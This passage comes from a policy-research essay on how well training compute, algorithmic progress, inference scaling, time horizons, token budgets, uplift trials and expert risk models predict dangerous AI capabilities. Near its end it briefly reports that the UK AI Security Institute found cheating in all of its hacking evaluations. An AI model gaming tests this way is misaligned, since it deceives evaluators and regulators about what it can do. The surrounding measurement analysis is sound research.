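| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Average | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

On average, the statistics from expert solutions more than halved the error, but they were the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA they were off by 6.9 points, while compute was almost exactly right. Compute and loss did about equally badly overall, so using loss, which is one link closer to the score, did not improve predictions in this test.

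Anyone who can measure a model's loss can calculate Patel and colleagues' statistics on the same day, so the improvement doesn't reduce lead time. This is a strong argument for better indicator design. The new statistics are closer to the score than general loss is, because they come from solutions to the same kind of problem, so causal distance may still explain the improvement. But a developer can move an indicator closer to the outcome without waiting. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model, because they can't see its word-by-word probabilities.

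The same approach may work even before a large run starts. Patel and colleagues used very small models to rank 25 collections of training text by how well a billion-parameter model would do after training on each. With about one hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute, they ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly. Testing small models directly on the benchmarks took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

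### What the best finished models can do

Most of these experiments stop at the end of pre-training, but the models people use have also been through post-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 open models, most of them post-trained, and estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, this ceiling was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard maths problems.

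The ceiling rose consistently with compute, but larger models straight from pre-training often scored lower than smaller ones. Compute is therefore a better predictor of what a skilled team could achieve than of what a particular model will do. A regulator might well prefer to know the ceiling, since relying on it would cause false alarms about badly made models but miss few dangerous ones.

The researchers then fitted the ceiling to one period of a few months and checked it against models from the next. It remained accurate on four of the six benchmarks. On the maths benchmark, new models kept exceeding it because the ceiling was rising for the same amount of compute. Forecasts of the next period's ceiling that used compute had an error only about a fifth lower than forecasts from a flat line that ignored compute.

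### A test at the frontier

The models in these studies are much smaller than those that concern regulators. Krajewski and colleagues' largest runs used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/250 of the EU threshold. Patel and colleagues' 18-fold forecast is based on a single model with seven billion parameters. Most of the benchmarks test common sense, school science or general knowledge, and none of the studies forecasts skill at hacking or laboratory biology.

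Ranking models is also easier than predicting when one will reach a dangerous level. In the invented example above, suppose compute in the largest runs grows fourfold a year. Near a score of 64%, a five-point error corresponds to about a third more or less compute, or a little over two months of growth. But scores of 26% and 31% are nearly fourfold apart in compute, or almost a year. The same error in score therefore shifts the predicted date most when scores are just above the level of guessing, which is where a forecaster who wants an early warning has to work.

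OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to record forecasts for various capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped others would too. A stricter version of this could settle much of the disagreement. Before a frontier run, the developer would give an outside body its forecasts for a fixed set of private tests, including hacking and biology tests. One forecast would use compute alone, another would add the mix of training data, and a third would use how well small models predict expert solutions to the same problems. Each would include a range as well as a single figure. The developer would update the forecasts a fifth of the way through the run and again when pre-training ended, adding the loss so far. Outside testers would then score the model before and after post-training.

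If distance causes the vagueness, all the early forecasts should be similarly poor and improve only as the run moves down the chain. If design causes it, the forecasts based on expert solutions should be clearly more accurate than the one based on compute made on the same day. If there is no single chain, the formulas should differ by skill and developer, so that a formula that works for one company's hacking scores fails for its biology scores or for another company's models.

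Several developers would have to do this over several generations of models, because luck affects each run and errors on related tests tend to be correlated. They could also repeat some of the smaller runs with different seeds to find out how much of the error is luck. The computing costs would be small next to those of the main run. The hardest part might be the expert solutions for the dangerous tests, since a worked solution to a weapons-making problem would itself have to be kept secure.

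## How far better methods can replace compute

Compute predicted accuracy fairly well when a developer such as Apple kept its methods fixed, but competing developers keep changing theirs to try to reach the same capability with less of some input (*algorithmic substitution*). For a regulator who counts FLOP, this substitution opens an *alternative pathway*, a route that the indicator doesn't cover but that leads to the same capability or harm.

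Suppose that a dangerous skill first appears in a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the amount at which EU law presumes systemic risk, and that the compute needed for the skill falls by a factor of three each year. A developer could then reach it with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. A threshold that stays at 10^25 covers the first model with the skill but not later ones trained with less compute.

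### How fast the compute requirement falls

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023, and newer estimates vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year when post-training is included. He gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

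The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a higher estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach each of about a dozen scores on an index of ten benchmarks. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. The paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year.

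The most recent estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is much lower, at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. It pools four earlier estimates and mainly reflects the compute needed to run a model, because Tadepalli wants to know how much automated research a laboratory could do with a fixed stock of chips.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Compute needed two years after a first model at 10^25 FLOP | Time for a tenfold fall |
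|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, mostly for running models | 2.5× | 1.6 × 10^24 | 30 months |
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10× | 10^23 | 12 months |
| MIRI, expected rate | 20× | 2.5 × 10^22 | 9 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

For a threshold on training compute, tenfold a year is probably the best replacement for the old figure, since Tadepalli's figure mostly concerns running models and MIRI's applies only to developers catching up with a leader. At that rate, a skill that took 10^25 FLOP to train would take a hundredth as much two years later, compared with a ninth under the old figure.

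Uncertainty about how fast the compute requirement falls may weaken a compute threshold more than the speed itself. If everyone knew that the requirement fell tenfold a year, a regulator could lower the threshold on a schedule. But after two years the skill would take 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP at Ho's lower rate and 4 × 10^21 at his upper rate, over 600 times less. After one year the two estimates differ only 25-fold, so the longer a threshold goes unrevised, the less certain it is which capabilities it covers. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of three- to sixtyfold and warns that training could eventually move to clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

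Some of the spread is noise, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use, and a line fitted to three or four models can have almost any slope. The compute needed to reach one score on MIRI's index fell 30,000-fold a year, while the compute needed for the next score up fell twofold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks directly for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and its estimates also vary widely.

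The disagreement between people is smaller. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that two models built with wasteful amounts of compute had made the trend look too steep. The author removed them, and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then forecast that the compute needed to match a Chinese model of September 2025 would fall nearly 13-fold in a year, but expected benchmark scores to exaggerate the real gain.

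### Compute is not price

A much-quoted figure of 13-fold a year instead describes the fall in what users pay to run a model that reaches a fixed benchmark score (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). For example, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) estimates that the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam of PhD-level science questions, fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

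Prices can fall without better methods, because chips improve and sellers can cut their profits. Chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the effect of better methods by taking the fall in prices of open-weight models, whose sellers face more competition, and dividing it by the improvement in hardware. Tadepalli's figure is a fall of about 3.2-fold a year in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score. A regulator who treated the 13-fold fall in price as a fall in training compute would therefore be adjusting the threshold for the wrong reason.

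### Better data and larger runs

If compute efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would use compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds that hard to believe because the two designs don't look so different, and it suggests two explanations.

Better training data can replace some compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is far below tenfold, but the runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, the benchmarks were easy, and the experiment left out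 post-training.

Spending reflects improvements in data that a count of FLOP misses. Epoch AI mentions that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue. A regulator could track data purchases alongside chip purchases, and they would give similar lead time. Data purchases might also show what kind of skill a developer was paying for, which chip orders can't.

The other explanation is that some methods save more compute in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. On this account, most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from the switch to Transformers and a later correction to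 the balance between model size and training text. The evidence for large runs is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude.

Small experiments can therefore understate a new method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. An outsider who tried it on a small model would see only the 10% gain. It also follows that part of the annual rate of efficiency improvement is an effect of growing compute, and that better methods would replace compute more slowly if training runs stopped growing.

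### Reasoning training, distillation and tools

In 2025, Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind described several ways capability can rise faster than the official count of compute. Three of them have very different consequences for a warning system.

*Reasoning training* rewards a model for working through problems step by step before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on a set of hard maths problems, while o1-high, which had reasoning training, scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, so a regulator tracking total training compute would have seen only a small increase. Epoch AI argues that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

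OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1-high from GPT-4o, and the compute figure is a best guess. o1-high also spends more computation on each answer, so some of the gain comes from that extra computation, not from training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used relatively more compute for reasoning training, about a fifth as much as for pre-training. Its score on a maths competition rose from 10% to 71% with that training.

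Reasoning training may not keep using so little compute relative to pre-training. When Epoch AI wrote its analysis, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at 10% of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase would make the two equal. After that, a compute total that includes post-training would reflect the increase, but one that counts only pre-training would not.

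In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. The ratio may be different for today's much larger models, but distillation is common. Meta, for instance, used its largest Llama 4 model to train the smaller ones. The total compute includes training the teacher and producing its predictions, but most rules count only the student's training.

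If the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can bring a student model close to that model's capability with much less compute, but it won't take the student further. Someone has to train the teacher model first, in a run large enough to notice. Tracking training compute therefore still gives warning that a capability is coming, but it doesn't show who will have it.

Tools add capability after training. Developers can give a model a web browser, a code editor or a program that divides up a long job. OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher with tools than without them, on the same training compute. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and became the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. They add that people with few resources have also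 built such systems, and that others can copy a design once it is public.

A developer can, in principle, measure the effects of reasoning training and distillation before release. The effect of tools is harder to measure, because other people may build better ones months later. The model's training compute and original test results will not have changed, so even test results, which are two links closer to the harm than compute, can go out of date.

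### More computation for each answer

*Inference scaling* means raising a model's performance by using more computation when it runs. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that this could undermine compute thresholds. If a smaller model can match a larger one by using more computation per answer, the size of the training run matters less.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the idea with public results on four benchmarks. He grouped models by their estimated training compute and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) they produced, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. For models from every half-year he examined, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

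He also estimated how much extra inference can make up for less training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, for one order of magnitude less training compute. He gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times as many tokens. Both figures fit an earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude.

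The increase in computation may be smaller than the increase in tokens, because a smaller model uses less computation per token. If a developer scales model size and training text equally, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters, so using 14 times as many tokens takes about 4.6 times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imprecise measure of computation.

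How well extra inference can replace training compute varies by task. One comparison used two open models from OpenAI, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which was easier for both models, the smaller one gained more. Extra inference therefore seems to be a poor substitute for training compute on the hardest tasks, which probably include many of the dangerous ones, though this evidence comes from only two models.

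Other cases are less reassuring. Goemans and colleagues report that a new technique let a four-billion-parameter Qwen model perform about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks their scores levelled off at a higher token count.

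A developer can also use long, expensive answers as training text for the next model. The next model would start with skills the previous one reached only by thinking for a long time, and the developer could repeat this without larger training runs. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't tell from public data whether any laboratory does this. But he found that the cost of running one standard set of benchmarks was falling about 73-fold a year, so producing such text is getting much cheaper.

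### When better methods need more compute

Better methods seem to be less of a problem for using compute as an indicator if developing them also takes compute. Researchers often need large experiments to find out whether an idea works, so a company with fewer chips might also make fewer discoveries.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model on this assumption. Its measure of capability is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. The model has two parts:

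Y = F(A × C)

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of the methods, so A × C is the compute that the run is effectively worth. E is the compute a company uses for experiments. The number λ describes how strongly progress responds to more experiments, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute, C and E grow at the same rate. If F is also a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same amount, then:

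growth of time horizon = constant × growth of research compute

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and the time horizon doubles every seven months, roughly the historical rates. If compute growth slowed to twofold a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon would double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers varied the compute and kept the methods nearly constant. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for how the developers had balanced model size and data. The trend levelled off a little at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

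OpenAI's own spending projections imply that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. If the trend simply continued, the time horizon would reach one month in 2029, but with this slowdown the formula gives 2033. If the system has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the slowdown delays the one-month horizon by seven years.

If this is right, research compute is a better indicator than the rates of substitution suggest, because it would predict better methods as well as larger models. A regulator would have to watch a company's total research compute instead of the size of a single training run. A slowdown in chip purchases would also mean that dangerous capabilities were probably further off.

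If compute stopped growing, the effect on time horizons would depend heavily on whether algorithms could keep improving without more of it. Tadepalli uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons. If algorithms kept improving at the same pace, time horizons would double every 285 days instead of the current 131. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress also needs more compute, so growth in time horizons would fall towards zero.

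### What has happened since the forecast

The model implies that time horizons should grow faster only if compute does. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and about 131 days since 2023, so growth became roughly 1.5 times as fast. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown steadily since 2020, at about fivefold a year. Growth in the capacity of newly sold AI chips slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Yet after the first reasoning models appeared, Epoch AI's general capability index rose 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning.

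Whitfill and colleagues could reply that their model concerns each company's total research compute, which may have grown faster than the largest training runs. Reasoning training might also have caused a one-off jump, after which the old pace would return, but it had not returned by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes a METR update in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a working week, and task length still doubles about every 3.6 months. A working month is about two doublings longer than a week, so at that pace models would reach it around the middle of 2027, well before even the 2029 date, which assumed no slowdown in compute.

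The dates therefore look wrong, and strict proportionality looks doubtful. The most important prediction, that progress would slow if compute growth did, remains untested because training runs have kept growing.

Measurement problems make this verdict less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the speed-up after 2023 may come from models passing through that easier range. This wouldn't explain a fast pace among tasks that take days, but those tasks have measurement problems of their own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving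 rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The assumption that only compute limits new methods is also weakening. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, and the result holds if the number of researchers grows about as fast as compute. AI systems that do research could make the two grow at different rates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI may account for about 80% of the acceleration. As of October, Google had found no significant acceleration of its own, so the effect may differ between laboratories.

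### Behind the frontier and at it

A better method can let one developer reach an existing capability with less compute and another go beyond any existing capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured both effects in 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on a hard general-knowledge exam.

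Behind the frontier, better methods replaced most of the compute once needed to reach a given score. The compute needed to score about 15%, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Between Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model's score rose from 30% to 85% while estimated compute rose about 5,000-fold. Improvements in methods shared across the field had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

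The 5,000-fold figure depends on an outside guess that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts it near 2 × 10^26, a twentieth as much. With the lower figure and the same formula, compute would still be the largest factor, but it would account for about three quarters of the improvement instead of more than all of it.

The study excludes reasoning models, and work on those models has since shown that better methods can replace compute at the frontier too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but beat it on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI had put more post-training into a smaller model. In September 2025, Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

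When better methods replace compute behind the frontier, a warning mostly becomes less specific about who might cause harm. The skill is already known from the frontier model, and its spread can be roughly dated because open models usually catch up in four to ten months. But suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, 50 can afford 10^24, and 500 can afford 10^23. If the compute required falls tenfold a year, the number of developers who could build a model with the skill rises from five to 500 in two years. If it falls threefold a year, this takes just over four years. A threshold at 10^25 FLOP would identify only the original five throughout.

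At the frontier, it is fairly clear which companies new capabilities could come from, because few have the data centres. It is less clear which skills will appear and when. Someone in 2025 who was watching for a training run larger than GPT-4.5's as the sign of the next advance would have missed GPT-5. Mertens and colleagues found that, even within one company, the most compute-efficient tenth of models got at least 41 times as much from their compute as the least efficient tenth. By their formula, two models from the same company with the same compute and release period could score 35% and 65%.

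These two kinds of substitution also require a threshold to move in opposite directions. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise with the largest training runs, about fivefold a year. One meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous skill has to fall, perhaps tenfold a year. If both started at 10^25 FLOP, after two years they would be 2.5 × 10^26 and 10^23, a 2,500-fold difference. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers defend using compute only for the rising threshold. They expect new capabilities to keep appearing in the models developers spend most on, so compute can still indicate which models deserve scrutiny.

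MIRI has proposed a treaty that would require state approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. Limits this low cover more of the developers behind the frontier, but also more research unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The Apple team's largest experimental run, at about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, would have needed approval. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, the limits would also have to fall tenfold each year to cover the same capabilities.

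## How well test results predict real use and harm

A regulator who can't rely on FLOP totals can test finished models instead. A test score is causally closer to harm than training compute is, and it relates to a particular skill. But the score only estimates that skill, and people may be unable to use the skill or may use it harmlessly. If the links between score and harm are noisy enough, being closer to harm makes an indicator little more precise.

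### The error in a time horizon

METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading Anthropic model of late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is 11 times the lower bound. At the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, time horizons take about 15 months to grow that much.

To produce such a figure, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and runs the AI system on the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve that shows how the system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. To get the interval, METR draws many random samples from its tasks, fits the curve again to each one, and discards the most extreme 5% of the results.

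The interval widens as models begin to succeed at the longest tasks. Suppose a test has 100 one-hour tasks but only five 16-hour ones. If a model completes 60 of the 100, its true success rate at one hour is probably between 50% and 70%. If it completes three of the five, its true rate at 16 hours could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. When models were failing at about an hour, the test had many tasks near the length where their success rate fell to 50%. Now a handful of results determines that length. Because few longer tasks remain to show where a model stops succeeding, the interval for Opus 4.5 extends further above the estimate (about fourfold) than below it (under threefold).

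The confidence intervals on METR's earlier time horizon estimates usually spanned about a factor of two in each direction. One of the main researchers behind the estimates says they have no idea whether the true time horizon for Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR's original set had only about 170 tasks, few of them longer than two hours, and most of the long ones had estimated rather than measured human completion times.

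Changing the test tasks can change a model's estimate even when the model stays the same. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, to about 5 hours 20 minutes, and the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for the old models and rose for the new ones, the doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89.

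By November 2026, METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, which is even harder to measure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much the missing long tasks can matter. It covers short-answer questions that the model has to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. The available questions gave a time horizon of 150 minutes. When the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would fail all of them, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes.

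These errors matter more for a threshold than for a trend. If a law imposed duties on models with a time horizon above eight hours, Opus 4.5 could have been above or below that limit. The trend covers models whose horizons range from seconds to hours, so a factor-of-two error in any one of them hardly changes the slope. Comparisons between models are also somewhat more precise than the individual figures, since the same tasks tend to be hard for different models.

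Whether a 50% success rate is enough also depends on the use. An attacker who can try again doesn't need a reliable model, because four independent attempts at 50% give a 94% chance of at least one success, while someone who wants to hand over important work may need a success rate of 98% or more. METR's researcher estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, far more than METR has. Horizons also vary by type of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

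### How much computation a test allows

An AI agent uses computation to plan, try things, check the results and start again, and testers have to set a limit. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied how much this limit matters by running leading models on hacking, software, maths and healthcare tasks with different token limits. On public software benchmarks, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's own hacking tasks only when they could use at least ten million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million.

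Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time it would take a skilled person. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model that runs out of tokens gets the same score as one that lacks the skill.

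AISI defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this horizon on hacking tasks from about two hours to about 14. The testers' choice of token limit changed the result sevenfold, a difference almost as large as the whole interval around METR's figure for Opus 4.5.

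The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the hacking horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, using a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so among models of the past year the trend is about 60% steeper with a 50-million limit. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three.

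More computation doesn't improve scores on every test. On a healthcare benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, as it can with code. Dangerous hacking skills are among those that tests with small budgets understate most, which is a problem for people monitoring them.

Tests can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. METR's researcher points out that developers can train models on any kind of task a computer can grade, so benchmarks of such tasks will tend to exaggerate real-world performance.

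A regulator can use scores from several budgets instead of looking for one correct budget. The score at a small budget roughly shows what a petty criminal could do now, and the score at a very large one shows what a government could do. If the 13-fold annual fall in prices applied to a hacking task that costs $10,000 in tokens today, it would cost less than $800 in a year. A high-budget test can therefore give early warning of what people with little money will soon be able to do, but only if the testers report the budget with the score.

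### From test scores to useful work

A model that completes long tasks in a test may not save people time at work. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced software developers as they worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they had known for years. METR decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when they could, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, so a survey would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

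The gap between scores and use may exist partly because METR's benchmark tasks require no prior knowledge of a project. The developers in the trial knew their own projects far better than the models did.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. By then, many developers were unwilling to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. The missing tasks probably included those on which AI helped most, so the true saving was probably larger. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

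The returning developers went from taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time, so AI's effect on their speed improved by a factor of about 1.45. Over a similar nine months, the best models' time horizons grew roughly sixfold. The comparison is loose because the intervals are wide and the two periods don't match exactly, but it suggests that a large gain in test scores can go with a modest gain in useful work. METR's researcher expects this partly because a model with twice the time horizon may need help half as often, but it probably fails in more complicated ways, so helping it takes longer each time.

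Trials of beginners in biology are also imprecise. So few people completed the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial (four with AI and five without) that, by a rough calculation, the true difference could be between nine percentage points in favour of the internet-only group and six in favour of AI. AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The largest gap on a single task was in growing cells, which 69% of people managed with AI and 55% without, and even that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues' computer-based test gives a much clearer result, but what it measures is further from real laboratory work. By the time such trials are published, the models they tested are also no longer the newest.

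There is better evidence that AI helps beginners with hacking. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that one model could build on another's progress, which saved time and money. Tests that score each model alone would miss this. RAND also found that models could solve nearly all the usual hacking puzzles (capture-the-flag tasks), and it recommends that future tests include people or systems that defend against the attacks.

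### Turning scores into probabilities of harm

Even a perfect measure of usefulness would not show how much damage to expect. Few recorded harms can be traced to AI with any confidence, so risk modellers rely on expert estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides a type of attack into factors such as the number of attackers and the damage from each success. Experts first estimate each factor without AI. They then give a best guess and a range for how it would change if an attacker had a model with a given benchmark score. A computer draws values from all these ranges thousands of times and multiplies them to produce a distribution of possible losses.

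The Cybench study by Murray and colleagues, from the same organisation, examines one of these steps, the creation of working malware. The researchers invited 20 experts to a two-hour online workshop. Seven completed it, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question. The experts worked in two separate groups. For each hacking task, they had seven and a half minutes to read about it and estimate how much a model that could solve it would help, five minutes to discuss their estimates within their group, and two and a half minutes to revise them.

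The table shows the final estimates of the five experts who remained. Everyone started from a 25% chance of success without AI.

| Time the fastest human team needed for the task | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

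Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messy, that isolated puzzles are weak evidence about it, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. For the hardest task, one group estimated that AI adds 45 to 50 percentage points, and the other estimated 13. Discussion made the experts within each group agree more closely, but the groups never talked to each other.

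The experts knew exactly what the imaginary model could do, so none of this disagreement came from errors in testing. Task difficulty accounts for about 53% of the variation across all 25 final estimates, and differences between experts account for the rest, though five experts are too few for a firm figure. The order of the questions may have pushed answers upwards, since several participants felt they ought to raise their estimate each time the task got harder. A better hacking test would not have settled the disagreement about whether hacking tests resemble crime, so Murray and colleagues recommend studying real use directly rather than building more puzzles of the same kind.

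The uncertainty grows when modellers multiply the six factors in their full scenario. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 5.5 either way, because the errors partly cancel. If the errors all went in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 64.

An expert might know quite well by what proportion a new model increases expected damage without knowing the total. For example, if AI changed only the success rate of the malware step, from 25% to 50%, the expected damage would double, whatever the number of criminals or the cost of each attack. This relative figure may be enough for a regulator deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, but it isn't enough for a law that sets a maximum acceptable loss.

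Reviewers can at least check numerical predictions against what happened. Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that if a model predicts ten times the usual damage and the records show no change, reviewers can look for the mistake. The cyberattacks of 2026 allow a rough check of this kind.

### Cyberattacks in 2026

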